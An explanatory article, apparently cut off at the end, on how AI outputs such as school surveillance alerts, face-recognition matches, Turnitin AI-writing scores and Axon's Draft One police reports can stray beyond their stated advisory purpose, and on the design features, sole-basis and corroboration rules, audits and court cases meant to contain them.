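# Keeping AI Writing and Classification Outputs Within Their Stated Purpose: Design, Organisational Rules and Audits

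## What it means for an AI output to stay within its stated purpose

Schools, police forces, hospitals and lenders now use AI tools that flag messages, match faces, score people or draft documents. Many of these tools come with the condition that the output is only advice and a person decides. In August 2023, Gaggle, a program that scans what pupils write on school accounts, flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had typed to her friends, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, later said that the school had not used the product as intended, which was to let staff step in before a problem reaches the police. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, also reports that a court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and that the school district did not respond to a request for comment.

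Patterson was describing a *stated purpose*, which is the use that a provider or a deploying organisation has declared for an AI output, along with any uses it rules out. The EU's AI Act has a narrower term, *intended purpose*, which covers only what the provider specifies. The provider and the deploying organisation can declare different purposes, and some disputes over misuse are about whose declaration counts. An *advisory output* is one that a person may weigh or ignore and that does not decide anything by itself.

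Problems start when an output meant only to advise ends up deciding something about a person. This can be an *adverse decision*, which harms the person concerned, such as a misconduct finding, an arrest, a dismissal or a refusal of care or credit. It can also be an *access decision*, which determines whether a person gets or keeps a service, benefit, loan, place or treatment. The categories overlap. Refusing a loan is both, while granting one is only an access decision and an arrest is only an adverse one.

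Declared uses matter because software that is harmless in one job can be harmful in another. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) give the example of a program that scores written text slightly inaccurately. Its scores do little damage as feedback on ungraded homework. If a school grades assignments with it, the errors may shift a pupil's annual ranking, and in a national exam they can keep someone out of a university. An accuracy test would give the same result for all of these uses.

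*Function creep* is the gradual use of a tool or its output for purposes beyond the stated one, and organisations seldom announce it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A case in Polk County, Florida, shows how such a change can be contestable. By Lurye's account, the school safety program there received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalisations followed under a state mental health law. Based on the same alerts, one can describe Gaggle as an early-warning tool working as intended or as a monitoring tool that has become a route into compulsory psychiatric examination.

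### Limiting the data and limiting the output

European data protection law has a related rule, called purpose limitation, but it governs the use of personal data rather than AI outputs as such. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, divide the rule into two duties. Purpose specification requires the organisation to declare its purpose before it collects any data. Compatible use requires any later processing to be compatible with that purpose, so a shop that took a customer's address for billing cannot use it to recommend products by location.

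Biega and Finck think specifying a purpose is largely a matter of skilled drafting. European regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but a video service that gave its purpose as providing personalised recommendations would very likely pass without changing what it does. The requirement that use be compatible with the stated purpose is a stronger constraint.

Both duties concern the data that goes into a system. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that the law lets trained models circulate freely. In their example, patients at a university hospital volunteer voice recordings for research, and researchers there train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. If the data and the model are anonymous, the hospital can sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on callers to its hotline. The GDPR applies once the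 insurer scores a particular applicant, but in practice an applicant who withholds consent will not get the policy. They therefore propose purpose limitation for models, under which nobody may train, use or transfer a model except for the purpose for which the data was originally collected.

Outputs need their own limit, separate from those on data and models. Even if the hospital keeps the recordings and the model to itself and runs the model only on its own patients, a score can leave the clinic in a letter, reach an employer and harm the patient. A broadly worded purpose would not have helped the girl in Tennessee either, because "student safety" covers both a talk with a teacher and a call to the police. Here too, a stated purpose constrains an output only if it names the decisions the output may and may not inform.

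### Four ways the boundary fails

A reviewer can have the authority and evidence to disagree with an output and still accept it. This is partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the aid misses. Researchers have measured this bias repeatedly in experiments, and Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

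In other cases, an output is passed on to someone who acts on it without having seen its limits. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that searches school camera images for guns, sent out an alert about a pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of chips. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts go to the police. Principals also receive the notifications, but "for awareness purposes".

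The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the boy. The alert had started as an image awaiting review, but it reached the officers as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

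Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture, which on a phone can hide the message cancelling the alert. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing. WMAR, a local television station, also reported a warning that the district loses control over the notifications once the police come in. School officials had initially said that Omnilert worked as intended. The district later accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained its administrators.

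A deadline can have the same effect even when nobody misunderstands anything. A 2023 Tennessee law requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. An official can safely forward a flagged message at once, but may break the law by spending a day finding out whether it was a joke. Patterson said he wished the school had treated the girl's joke as a "teachable moment", but the law leaves little time for that.

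Administrators can change what a tool does through its settings without changing its stated purpose. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class for nudity, and district officials say they later adjusted the software to reduce false alerts. That was a sensible use of an administrator's powers, but the same powers can remove a safeguard. Suppose a drafting tool plants a known mistake, a *seeded error*, in each draft to test whether the reviewer reads and corrects it. An administrator who finds that this irritates the staff can switch it off.

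### Design, rules and audits

Organisations have three kinds of control against these failures. Design features are built into the tool, such as the seeded error or a screen that shows an alert and its cancellation together. Organisational rules set out who may do what with the output. Audits check afterwards whether people followed the rules, and they depend on an *audit trail*, a record of who generated, viewed, changed or acted on an output, and when. Audits fail when records are missing. Baltimore County told the inspector general that it had trained principals in person before it activated Omnilert, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs.

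An audit also has to use the right measure of error. Lurye reports that Gaggle produced more than 1,200 alerts in Lawrence in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. That is the share of alerts that were wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative cases that a classifier wrongly flags, so calculating it also requires the number of harmless messages that Gaggle scanned and let pass. If pupils wrote a million harmless messages, 800 false alerts would make a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent, even though about two-thirds of alerts were wrong. Both figures would be correct, so a vendor or a critic could quote whichever suited their case.

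### Sole-basis and corroboration rules

A *sole-basis rule* forbids an organisation from basing an adverse decision on an AI output alone. A *corroboration rule* is stricter, and requires evidence not derived from the output before anyone acts on the output. The distinction matters because almost anything else in the file will satisfy a sole-basis rule, including a vague recollection or an impression an investigator formed after seeing the output.

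Police use of face recognition shows that the added evidence may be worth little. Departments commonly warn officers that a match is only a lead and that they must investigate further. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes three wrongful arrests in Detroit in which officers did take a further step: they put the matched photograph in a line-up with five others, and the witness picked it. (Wessler works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented one of the three people arrested.) But the software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's, so even when it returns the wrong person, that person will tend to look more like the suspect than the other five do, and the witness is apt to pick them.

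A second piece of evidence supports the first to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the first is right than when it is wrong. A witness may pick the matched person from a line-up built around the match whether the match is right or wrong. Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the line-up.

That line-up passes a sole-basis rule but fails a corroboration rule, and few agencies say which they mean. According to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, agencies rarely define how much additional evidence officers must collect, or how independent it must be. Detroit has since moved closer to requiring corroboration. Its police may not conduct line-ups based solely on face recognition leads, under a settlement described on ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* page. Because the restriction still uses the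 word "solely", there could be disputes about how weak the additional evidence may be.

### The argument over human review

Either rule leaves a person in charge of the last step, but Green doubts that this protects people much. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms worldwide. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for human input that is "meaningful". The restrictions on solely automated decisions have the same loophole as a sole-basis rule, because as written they don't apply if a person is even nominally involved.

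Green argues more broadly that discretion fails even when staff really have it. In most of the research he reviews, people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and they override the wrong recommendations. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so have detained more people. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the human decision differs from the recommendation. European and British regulators have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. Green replies that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many overrides, and stop using it if nobody can improve it.

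Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a faulty tool easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to consult it if it may never change any. Judicial discretion eased the court's worry about the score's errors without correcting them.

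Blame also shifts. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it a "second opinion" when the public objected. Green argues that when such a tool does harm, the official at the desk takes the blame, while the vendor and the agency's leaders escape it. Patterson's answer about Tennessee is somewhat similar, though it may still be true.

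Green does not propose removing human review, because the algorithm would then act alone, and he accepts that some decisions need a judgement about one person's circumstances that fixed rules cannot supply. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the score's errors. At Kenwood, the reviewers reached the right conclusion within two minutes, and the armed response happened because the principal bypassed them. The Banner reports that Omnilert has issued thousands of alerts in the school's county since 2023, and that fewer than 1% have required a call to the police. If every alert had gone straight to the police, officers would have been sent out thousands of times unnecessarily.

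Perhaps review works better when the reviewer can inspect what the system assessed. Safety staff in Baltimore County could look at a picture and see whether it showed a gun. A judge with a risk score has nothing comparable to inspect, and Green points out that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. The false alarm in Lawrence fits this explanation. The photographs had disappeared automatically from the pupils' drives, and pupils needed backup copies to show that there had been no nudity. Allegheny fits less well because staff there were judging a score.

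Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify the tool in writing with evidence that people can oversee it, and then to win approval from the public or an elected body. He thinks some designs are worth testing, such as asking staff to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test its people and its algorithm together before using the algorithm.

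## AI-writing detector scores in university misconduct cases

An AI-writing detector estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Many universities got theirs from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker they already used. Turnitin warns customers that its detector can make mistakes and that a score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions" against a student, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025), a radio station's news summary. In practice, universities have to enforce this sole-basis rule themselves, because Turnitin does not sit on misconduct panels.

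### What the score measures

A plagiarism checker compares an essay with a bank of published work and earlier student papers, and shows the teacher any matching passages to compare with their sources. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guidance, explains that freshly generated text isn't in any such bank. A detector therefore has to work from patterns in the writing. Mario Landman, of a South African private education group, describes these patterns in IT-Online as statistical signatures. They include perplexity, which is how predictable the wording is, and burstiness, which is roughly how much the sentences vary.

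Language models tend to produce predictable, even prose, but so do plenty of people. A student writing in a second language may stick to phrases that are known to be safe. Steptoe cites a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, who found that detectors consistently misclassified samples by non-native English writers and got native writers' samples right. The detectors they tested are now old. The worry persists in Britain, where international students make up 24 per cent of all students and 51 per cent of postgraduates, and where HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) argues that universities treat them as the highest-risk group for cheating while depending on their fees. (HEPI is a higher education think tank.)

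People also misread the scores. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that its software classifies as AI-written. Steptoe describes detector scores as likelihoods, so that 85 per cent would mean an 85 per cent chance of AI use, and some products do report a probability. A Turnitin score of 100 per cent means only that the software classified all the text it assessed as AI-written. It does not measure how often the software is right about such essays. No score can establish misconduct, because that depends on what the course allowed.

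Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown no number for results between 0 and 20 per cent. The company told Luckhurst, in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, that it does this to minimise unfounded accusations and accepts that it will miss some AI-written text as a result. Instructors can't cite a score they haven't seen, so this probably protects students better than a written warning about low scores would. It doesn't protect students who wrote their own work but get a high score.

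### How often a flag is right

A hearing panel needs to know the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written. The false positive rate doesn't give this, because it describes only what happens to human-written essays. The panel also needs to know how common AI-written essays are. Let *p* be the share of essays that are AI-written, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

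chance that a flagged essay is AI-written = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which 10 per cent are AI-written, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so about 90 per cent of its flags are right. If only 2 per cent of the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 160 AI-written essays and 98 human-written ones, and only about 62 per cent of its flags are right.

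| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 10% of essays are AI-written | Flags that are right if 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 62% |
| 4% | 69% | 29% |

The 10 per cent figure is plausible for heavy use. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* (2026), Borek, a senior director at Turnitin, calls heavy, inappropriate use "a minority behaviour" among students. The version of the article on the news site FutureFive reports that one in ten Australian submissions contained more than 80 per cent AI text, compared with 19.4 per cent of submissions in the United States. At the American rate, about 95 per cent of flags would be right. But these shares presumably come from Turnitin's detector, so they include its mistakes. They also cover work of every kind, and the rate may be much lower for an instructor whose students mostly write in class.

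In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026), a vice provost at Washington State University, estimated that a 1 per cent false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments the university ran through Turnitin in autumn 2024. This is an upper estimate at that rate, because the rate applies only to human-written work. If a tenth of the assessments were AI-written, the expected number would be about 1,337. Davis gives Turnitin's claimed rate as 1 to 2 per cent, and at 2 per cent the upper estimate would double.

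Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate gives an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree about a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). That assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If a student's ordinary style resembles AI text, the software may flag them repeatedly while most of their classmates are never flagged. An instructor could then mistake a second flag for confirmation of the first.

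Much of this depends on the detector's error rate, which is disputed. Turnitin told Luckhurst that it tests to keep false positives under 1 per cent. Davis notes that other studies have found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those whose first language isn't English. Luckhurst also describes an independent test of Turnitin's detector on a small set of documents that mixed human and AI writing. Turnitin replied that its scores had risen with the amount of AI text, as they should, and that real submissions could give different results.

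If a detector really had a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent on student essays, the base-rate objection would mostly no longer apply, and a flag would be strong evidence that a model wrote the text. A panel would still have to decide whether the student had broken a rule, and the student still could not inspect the reasoning behind the score.

### What happened to the sole-basis rule

Washington State already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone. According to Davis, 33 per cent of the hearing-board cases about AI use in 2023–2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector result had no other supporting evidence. Instructors had filed these complaints despite the rule, so the students had to go through a hearing before anyone applied it.

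The 33 per cent doesn't show how many of the students were innocent, because a student who had used AI would also have won if a detector score was the only evidence. It also covers only cases that reached the board, and instructors may have dropped many more flags after talking with the student. The board's own standard comes close to a corroboration rule. Washington State University tells instructors in its *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* that no single item should stand alone and that the board looks for corroboration across several sources.

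Y94 reported that internal documents show nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor at the university, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

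A dismissal rate of a quarter could mean that investigators were doing their job, or that staff were referring students on weak evidence. To find out, the university would have to check the evidence submitted with each referral. The investigations themselves also harmed students. Some waited six months with "results withheld" on their transcripts, including Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student who was at the stage of applying for graduate jobs. If a rule against using a detector score as the sole basis for a decision covers only the final finding, a university can still withhold results because of a score. An employer who sees the transcript won't know that the case is still open.

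The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* discusses Australian news reports of falsely accused students who had to prove their own innocence. Once an instructor has a detector score, the student has to rebut it, and a student who wrote the essay in one sitting without saving drafts has very little evidence to use.

### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby, who has an autism diagnosis, started at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. That November he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme for autistic students. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met with him, and reported him for using AI. In the report, Oelze cited a Turnitin score of 100 per cent. He also wrote that Newby denied that AI had fabricated the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing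 assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text.

Newby sent written objections to Michael Lacombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer. He included results from two other detectors that his parents had run the essay through, both of which gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. On 3 December Lacombe notified him that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would put a hold on his registration.

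The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to consider the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, it seemed that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Oelze thought he had reported a suspicion, but the office had treated his report as the verdict. A similar misunderstanding turned the gun alert at Kenwood High School into a police matter.

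Newby appealed to Lacombe, who denied the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found Oelze's evidence sufficient. Newby then went to court. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. Adelphi argued that it had rational evidence and that only its academic integrity code applied, not its code of conduct, which granted wider rights.

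Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, rejected both arguments. In the trial judge's view, Oelze's email undermined the report on which the whole case depended, so the finding had no valid basis. The code of conduct did apply, and it entitled Newby to an adviser, but he never got one. Lacombe had failed to consider the results from the two other detectors. He had also heard the appeal against his own determination, which made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber annulled the finding, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge the matter from Newby's record. Newby had also asked for his tuition and costs, but the order denied every request it did not specifically address.

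Lacombe's mistake was to ignore Newby's detector results, which are the same kind of evidence as Turnitin's. The two low scores show that detectors gave conflicting results for the essay, though they don't prove that Newby wrote it, especially since the family picked the detectors. To explain why Turnitin's score outweighed the other two, Lacombe would have had to look at other evidence, such as Newby's earlier writing or the tutor's account of their work together. Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI, how accurate Turnitin's detector is, or whether a university may ever rely on a score.

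### Yang v. Neprash

The University of Minnesota won its case after imposing a far heavier penalty. In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, sat an eight-hour qualifying exam that prohibited AI tools. *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, says the graders thought his answers didn't fit his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's output and found near-identical examples and phrasing.

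Yang replied with a 35-page defence and chose a formal hearing before a panel of five faculty members and students. An advocate represented him, and he could question witnesses and present evidence. When the advocate tried to generate ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the comparison, the chair stopped the demonstration, saying that the panel does not create new evidence. The panel unanimously found against him. The university expelled him, a vice provost upheld the expulsion on appeal, and Yang lost his right to stay in the United States as a student.

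Yang has denied the allegation throughout. Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion* reports that he also filed a complaint with the state alleging national-origin discrimination. He sued in federal court for more than $4 million and reinstatement. The court dismissed the suit on 31 October 2025, finding that the university had given him detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence, and an appeal. LCW describes the dismissal as without prejudice, which would let Yang sue again, while Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed his substantive due process claim with prejudice. Both may be right, since the court considered his procedural claims premature and may have dismissed only those without prejudice.

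A state appeal court then affirmed the expulsion in February 2026. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the university's evidence included an AI-probability score, over Yang's objection, but the panel did not rely on it. The panel instead pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.

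Steptoe contrasts the two cases and warns universities against relying too heavily on detectors. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't come from the courts, neither of which ruled on whether detectors work.

The universities' procedures better explain the outcomes of the two cases. Adelphi broke its own rules when it ordered a student to attend a workshop, perhaps because the penalty seemed too small to need much process. Minnesota held a full hearing before expelling a student. The legal tests also differed, because Minnesota is a public university and the federal court applied constitutional standards that give academic judgement wide latitude.

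Minnesota's evidence could also be wrong. Davis notes that even experts at spotting AI text can have false positive rates of 4 per cent or more, higher than the rate Turnitin claims. The comparison with ChatGPT is stronger evidence where the shared wording is unusual, because two competent answers to a standard question will have a good deal in common anyway. Unlike Newby, Yang had a chance to contest the evidence before people who had not already decided the case.

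### Removing the score or changing the task

Many universities have decided that AI-writing detectors are not worth using. HEPI lists the University of Waterloo, which dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Curtin University, which did the same in January 2026. ITWeb reports that in South Africa, Cape Town switched its detector off in October 2025, Stellenbosch did so at the end of that year, and the University of the Free State set 1 July 2026 as its switch-off date. RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025) lists Massey, Auckland and Victoria among the New Zealand universities that do not use a detector.

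Universities have dropped AI detectors for different reasons. Washington State cancelled its detector in February 2026, and Davis cited false positives, distress among accused students, and the fact that only instructors could see the score, so students had no chance to raise a problem first. The University of New England in Australia switched its detector off the same month because it had redesigned its assessment. The new design leaves no use for a detector, since, according to UNE, students may use AI freely in learning tasks and complete the tasks that assure their competence in controlled conditions.

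Washington State had made no such change university-wide, and some of its faculty objected. A post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* pointed out that the university already prohibited relying on a detector score alone, and was now withdrawing the tool largely because of uses it had already banned. Some instructors had treated a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. They lost that prompt mid-semester, with little warning and no replacement, while the university was buying more AI products and encouraging people to use them. Online and writing-heavy courses can't easily move to supervised exams.

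In its published response, the Senate accepted that faculty should have had more notice and could use more tools. It also said that faculty generally do not rely on the detector alone, which is hard to reconcile with the hearing-board figure unless the cases that reach the board are unusual. Davis defended the decision by citing false positives and student complaints. His memo recommends redesigning assessments and lists resources for doing so, but that is little help to an instructor who already has a suspicious essay to mark.

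Cancelling a detector licence also doesn't stop anyone from pasting an essay into a free detector website, and the university would no longer know how many essays staff had checked. Davis warns that sending student work to an outside detector may breach students' intellectual property and privacy rights. Information Age's *Australian students using AI to complete assessments* describes a 2025 survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, in which over a third said they used AI-detection software.

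Universities could also keep the detector for screening but bar its scores from formal complaints. Steptoe recommends a milder approach, treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student and letting the student challenge the detector's reliability. A full bar would have stopped the score-only cases at Washington State before they reached the board, but it wouldn't stop the score from influencing the instructor. An instructor who has just seen "100 per cent" may find an essay's style suspicious when they otherwise wouldn't have, and then cite the style in the complaint as if it were separate evidence. A document's revision history is better corroboration because it existed before the flag.

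That is one reason to ask for drafts or an interview. The FutureFive version of Borek's article proposes that a teacher first compare the work with the student's usual style, then talk openly with the student, and that the school provide a genuine appeal if the student still denies the allegation. Borek also recommends tools that show teachers how a draft developed, an approach in which Turnitin has a commercial interest. However, Tasmania's school certification authority, TASC, reports in its *Summary of Teacher Survey Feedback AI Use in Folios June 2026* (2026) that teachers who have tried draft checkpoints, version history and oral questioning find them time-consuming and only partially effective. Many said they cannot reliably prove AI use. An interview can also go wrong, as Newby's did when his remark about Grammarly ended up in the report against him.

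New South Wales has reduced how much school marks can depend on take-home work. On 16 September 2026 the NSW Education Standards Authority (NESA) changed its binding rules for the final two years of school. NESA's *Formal assessment programs and tasks* (2026) allows schools to set at most one take-home task per course, worth no more than 15 per cent of the school-based mark. For the Higher School Certificate, the final qualification, this is 7.5 per cent of the total mark, according to a ministerial release listed by NESA. Schools must also design tasks so that marks reflect the student's own knowledge, and teachers must base marks for the certificate on evidence of that knowledge.

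The binding rules do not mention detectors. NESA's separate advice, *Use of AI by students for the HSC*, tells schools not to make detectors the main safeguard, and to treat any result as "only one input" for a teacher's review and never as sole proof. The NSW Department of Education's *Preventing and managing malpractice in Stage 6 school-based assessment* (2026) calls detectors unreliable and does not recommend them.

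The cap limits the damage from a wrong judgement in either direction, which no warning about scores can do. But because teachers must mark on evidence of a student's own knowledge, a teacher who doubts that a student wrote an essay could give it a low mark without alleging misconduct, and so without a misconduct process. The student can appeal the mark, and the school must resolve the appeal within two weeks of returning the task. The cap does not apply to courses with major projects or practical exams, including English Extension 2, History Extension, and Society and Culture. Students in these courses may do much of their assessed work at home, and their teachers will still have to decide who wrote it.

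## AI-drafted police reports

A police department that buys an AI drafting tool wants its officers to use it. The dispute is over how far the finished report is still the officer's own account, whereas universities argue over whether a student used AI at all.

The best-known tool is Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a written narrative of the incident. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and is the leading seller of police body cameras, launched it in April 2024. By mid-2026, Axon claimed that 600 American police departments had used it to draft 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

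Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the company's AI tools as support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it, and says officers are responsible for checking the draft. The stated purpose is therefore to produce a first draft of the officer's own account, which the officer must correct and sign. The draft is advisory only until the officer signs it, when it becomes the police report, so any control on it has to work before then. KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* points out that prosecutors decide charges, judges decide bail and defendants plan their defence partly on the basis of the report.

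### From recording to narrative

When an officer stops recording, the body camera uploads its audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft from Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool. The officer chooses one or more recordings and a length between about 200 and 800 words. They also enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether anyone was arrested. Draft One then suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, which the officer can type or dictate. A language model writes the narrative, normally in the first person. The officer previews it, inserts it into an editor, revises it, and either copies it into the department's records system or submits it to a supervisor.

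The model drafts from spoken words, without the video, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. Rebecca Baum, a prosecutor in San Mateo County, California, told KQED that audio doesn't convey a witness's demeanour, an injury or signs of intoxication. Axon advises officers to narrate what they see. Wendy Venegas, an officer in East Palo Alto, now mentions a broken mirror or a bloody knife aloud so that the microphone picks it up. Narrating makes drafts fuller, but it also lets an officer put a claim into the report by saying it at the scene. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has documented officers shouting "stop resisting" at people who were complying. Axon's Noah Spitzer-Williams called that a real concern but did not think Draft One would make it worse.

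The software can also misreport what people said. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test on a past case in which Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were no threats. The officer reviewing the draft caught the mistake. In Utah, a drafting tool reported that an officer had turned into a frog after it picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background during a traffic stop.

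A subtler problem is that reading the software's draft may alter the officer's memory. By default the officer signs a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection, but they have usually read the software's version before writing their own. The ACLU considers this problem impossible to fix. The step before drafting could help a little, because an officer who dictates an account there does so before seeing the narrative. However, Axon's system logs only that the officer dictated or typed something at that step and doesn't store the words, so the one passage that was certainly the officer's own is lost.

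### What each control can show

Where the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, Draft One leaves a bracketed note beginning "INSERT", and an officer who tries to submit a report with a note still in it gets an error message. This check only covers gaps the software has recognised, so it doesn't catch a sentence that is complete but false. An officer can also clear the error by deleting the note without supplying the missing fact.

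An agency can also have Draft One insert deliberate errors, which Axon calls "obvious errors", into the text. They appear once the officer moves the draft from the preview to the editor, and the officer must remove them before copying or submitting the narrative. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. Police in Warren, Michigan, showed the Detroit television station WXYZ a draft in which the main suspect had an alibi involving a time loop.

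Deleting the squirrels shows only that an officer looked at that sentence. An officer can pass the test by skimming for nonsense, because anyone can tell that the squirrels don't belong without having been at the scene or remembering anything about it. The invented threat in the Australian draft would look normal in almost any report about a frightened woman and a gun, so only someone who remembered the conversation or replayed it would object. The log entries that Axon lists also don't include failed attempts to submit, so an agency wouldn't learn from them which officers had tried to file a report with the squirrels still in it.

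The third control is a minimum-change threshold, which an agency can set at 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the draft's words. It can block officers who fall short or only notify them. Deleting or moving words counts towards the total, as does replacing an "INSERT" note with text, but removing a seeded error doesn't. On a 400-word draft, 10 per cent is 40 words, so an officer could reach it by filling four gaps with ten words each, or by cutting one paragraph, without reading the rest. An officer who checks every line against the recording and finds it correct still has to make unnecessary changes to meet the threshold.

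Agencies can also block drafts for particular incidents. By default, Draft One will not write a narrative for a felony or for any case with an arrest, though an agency can lift both restrictions. Unlike the other controls, this one doesn't depend on the officer's attention. It prevents the tool's use in the cases where a mistake is most likely to put someone in jail. But the officer enters the incident type and charge, so a blocked officer can change the entry and try again. The log records both attempts, so an auditor can find them.

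Before the narrative leaves Draft One, the officer types their name under an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Agencies may reword this acknowledgement. In the version for departments that use another company's records system, an officer can copy passages of 250 characters, up to half the draft, before the acknowledgement appears.

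The officer who signs an AI-drafted report is responsible for it. "The software does not testify," Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told a conference of police chiefs in October 2026. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he also described how an officer may check the first few drafts against notes and recordings, find dozens of them accurate, and gradually stop reading closely. This is automation bias, and the officer would sign the same statement whether or not they had read the draft closely.

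Finally, the log records who requested a draft, from which recordings, and when someone signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting. Auditors could learn more from this log than departments seem to. The time between the request and the signature is an upper limit on how long the officer spent reviewing, so an officer who signs a 600-word narrative two minutes after requesting it can't have checked it against a half-hour recording. A long gap shows much less, because the officer may have been out on another call.

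Lacking permission to watch the footage can undermine all of these controls. In Axon's evidence system, people in a new user role can read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot watch the footage unless an administrator allows it. An officer without that permission can compare the draft only with the transcript, which may be the source of the mistake.

### What departments did with the settings

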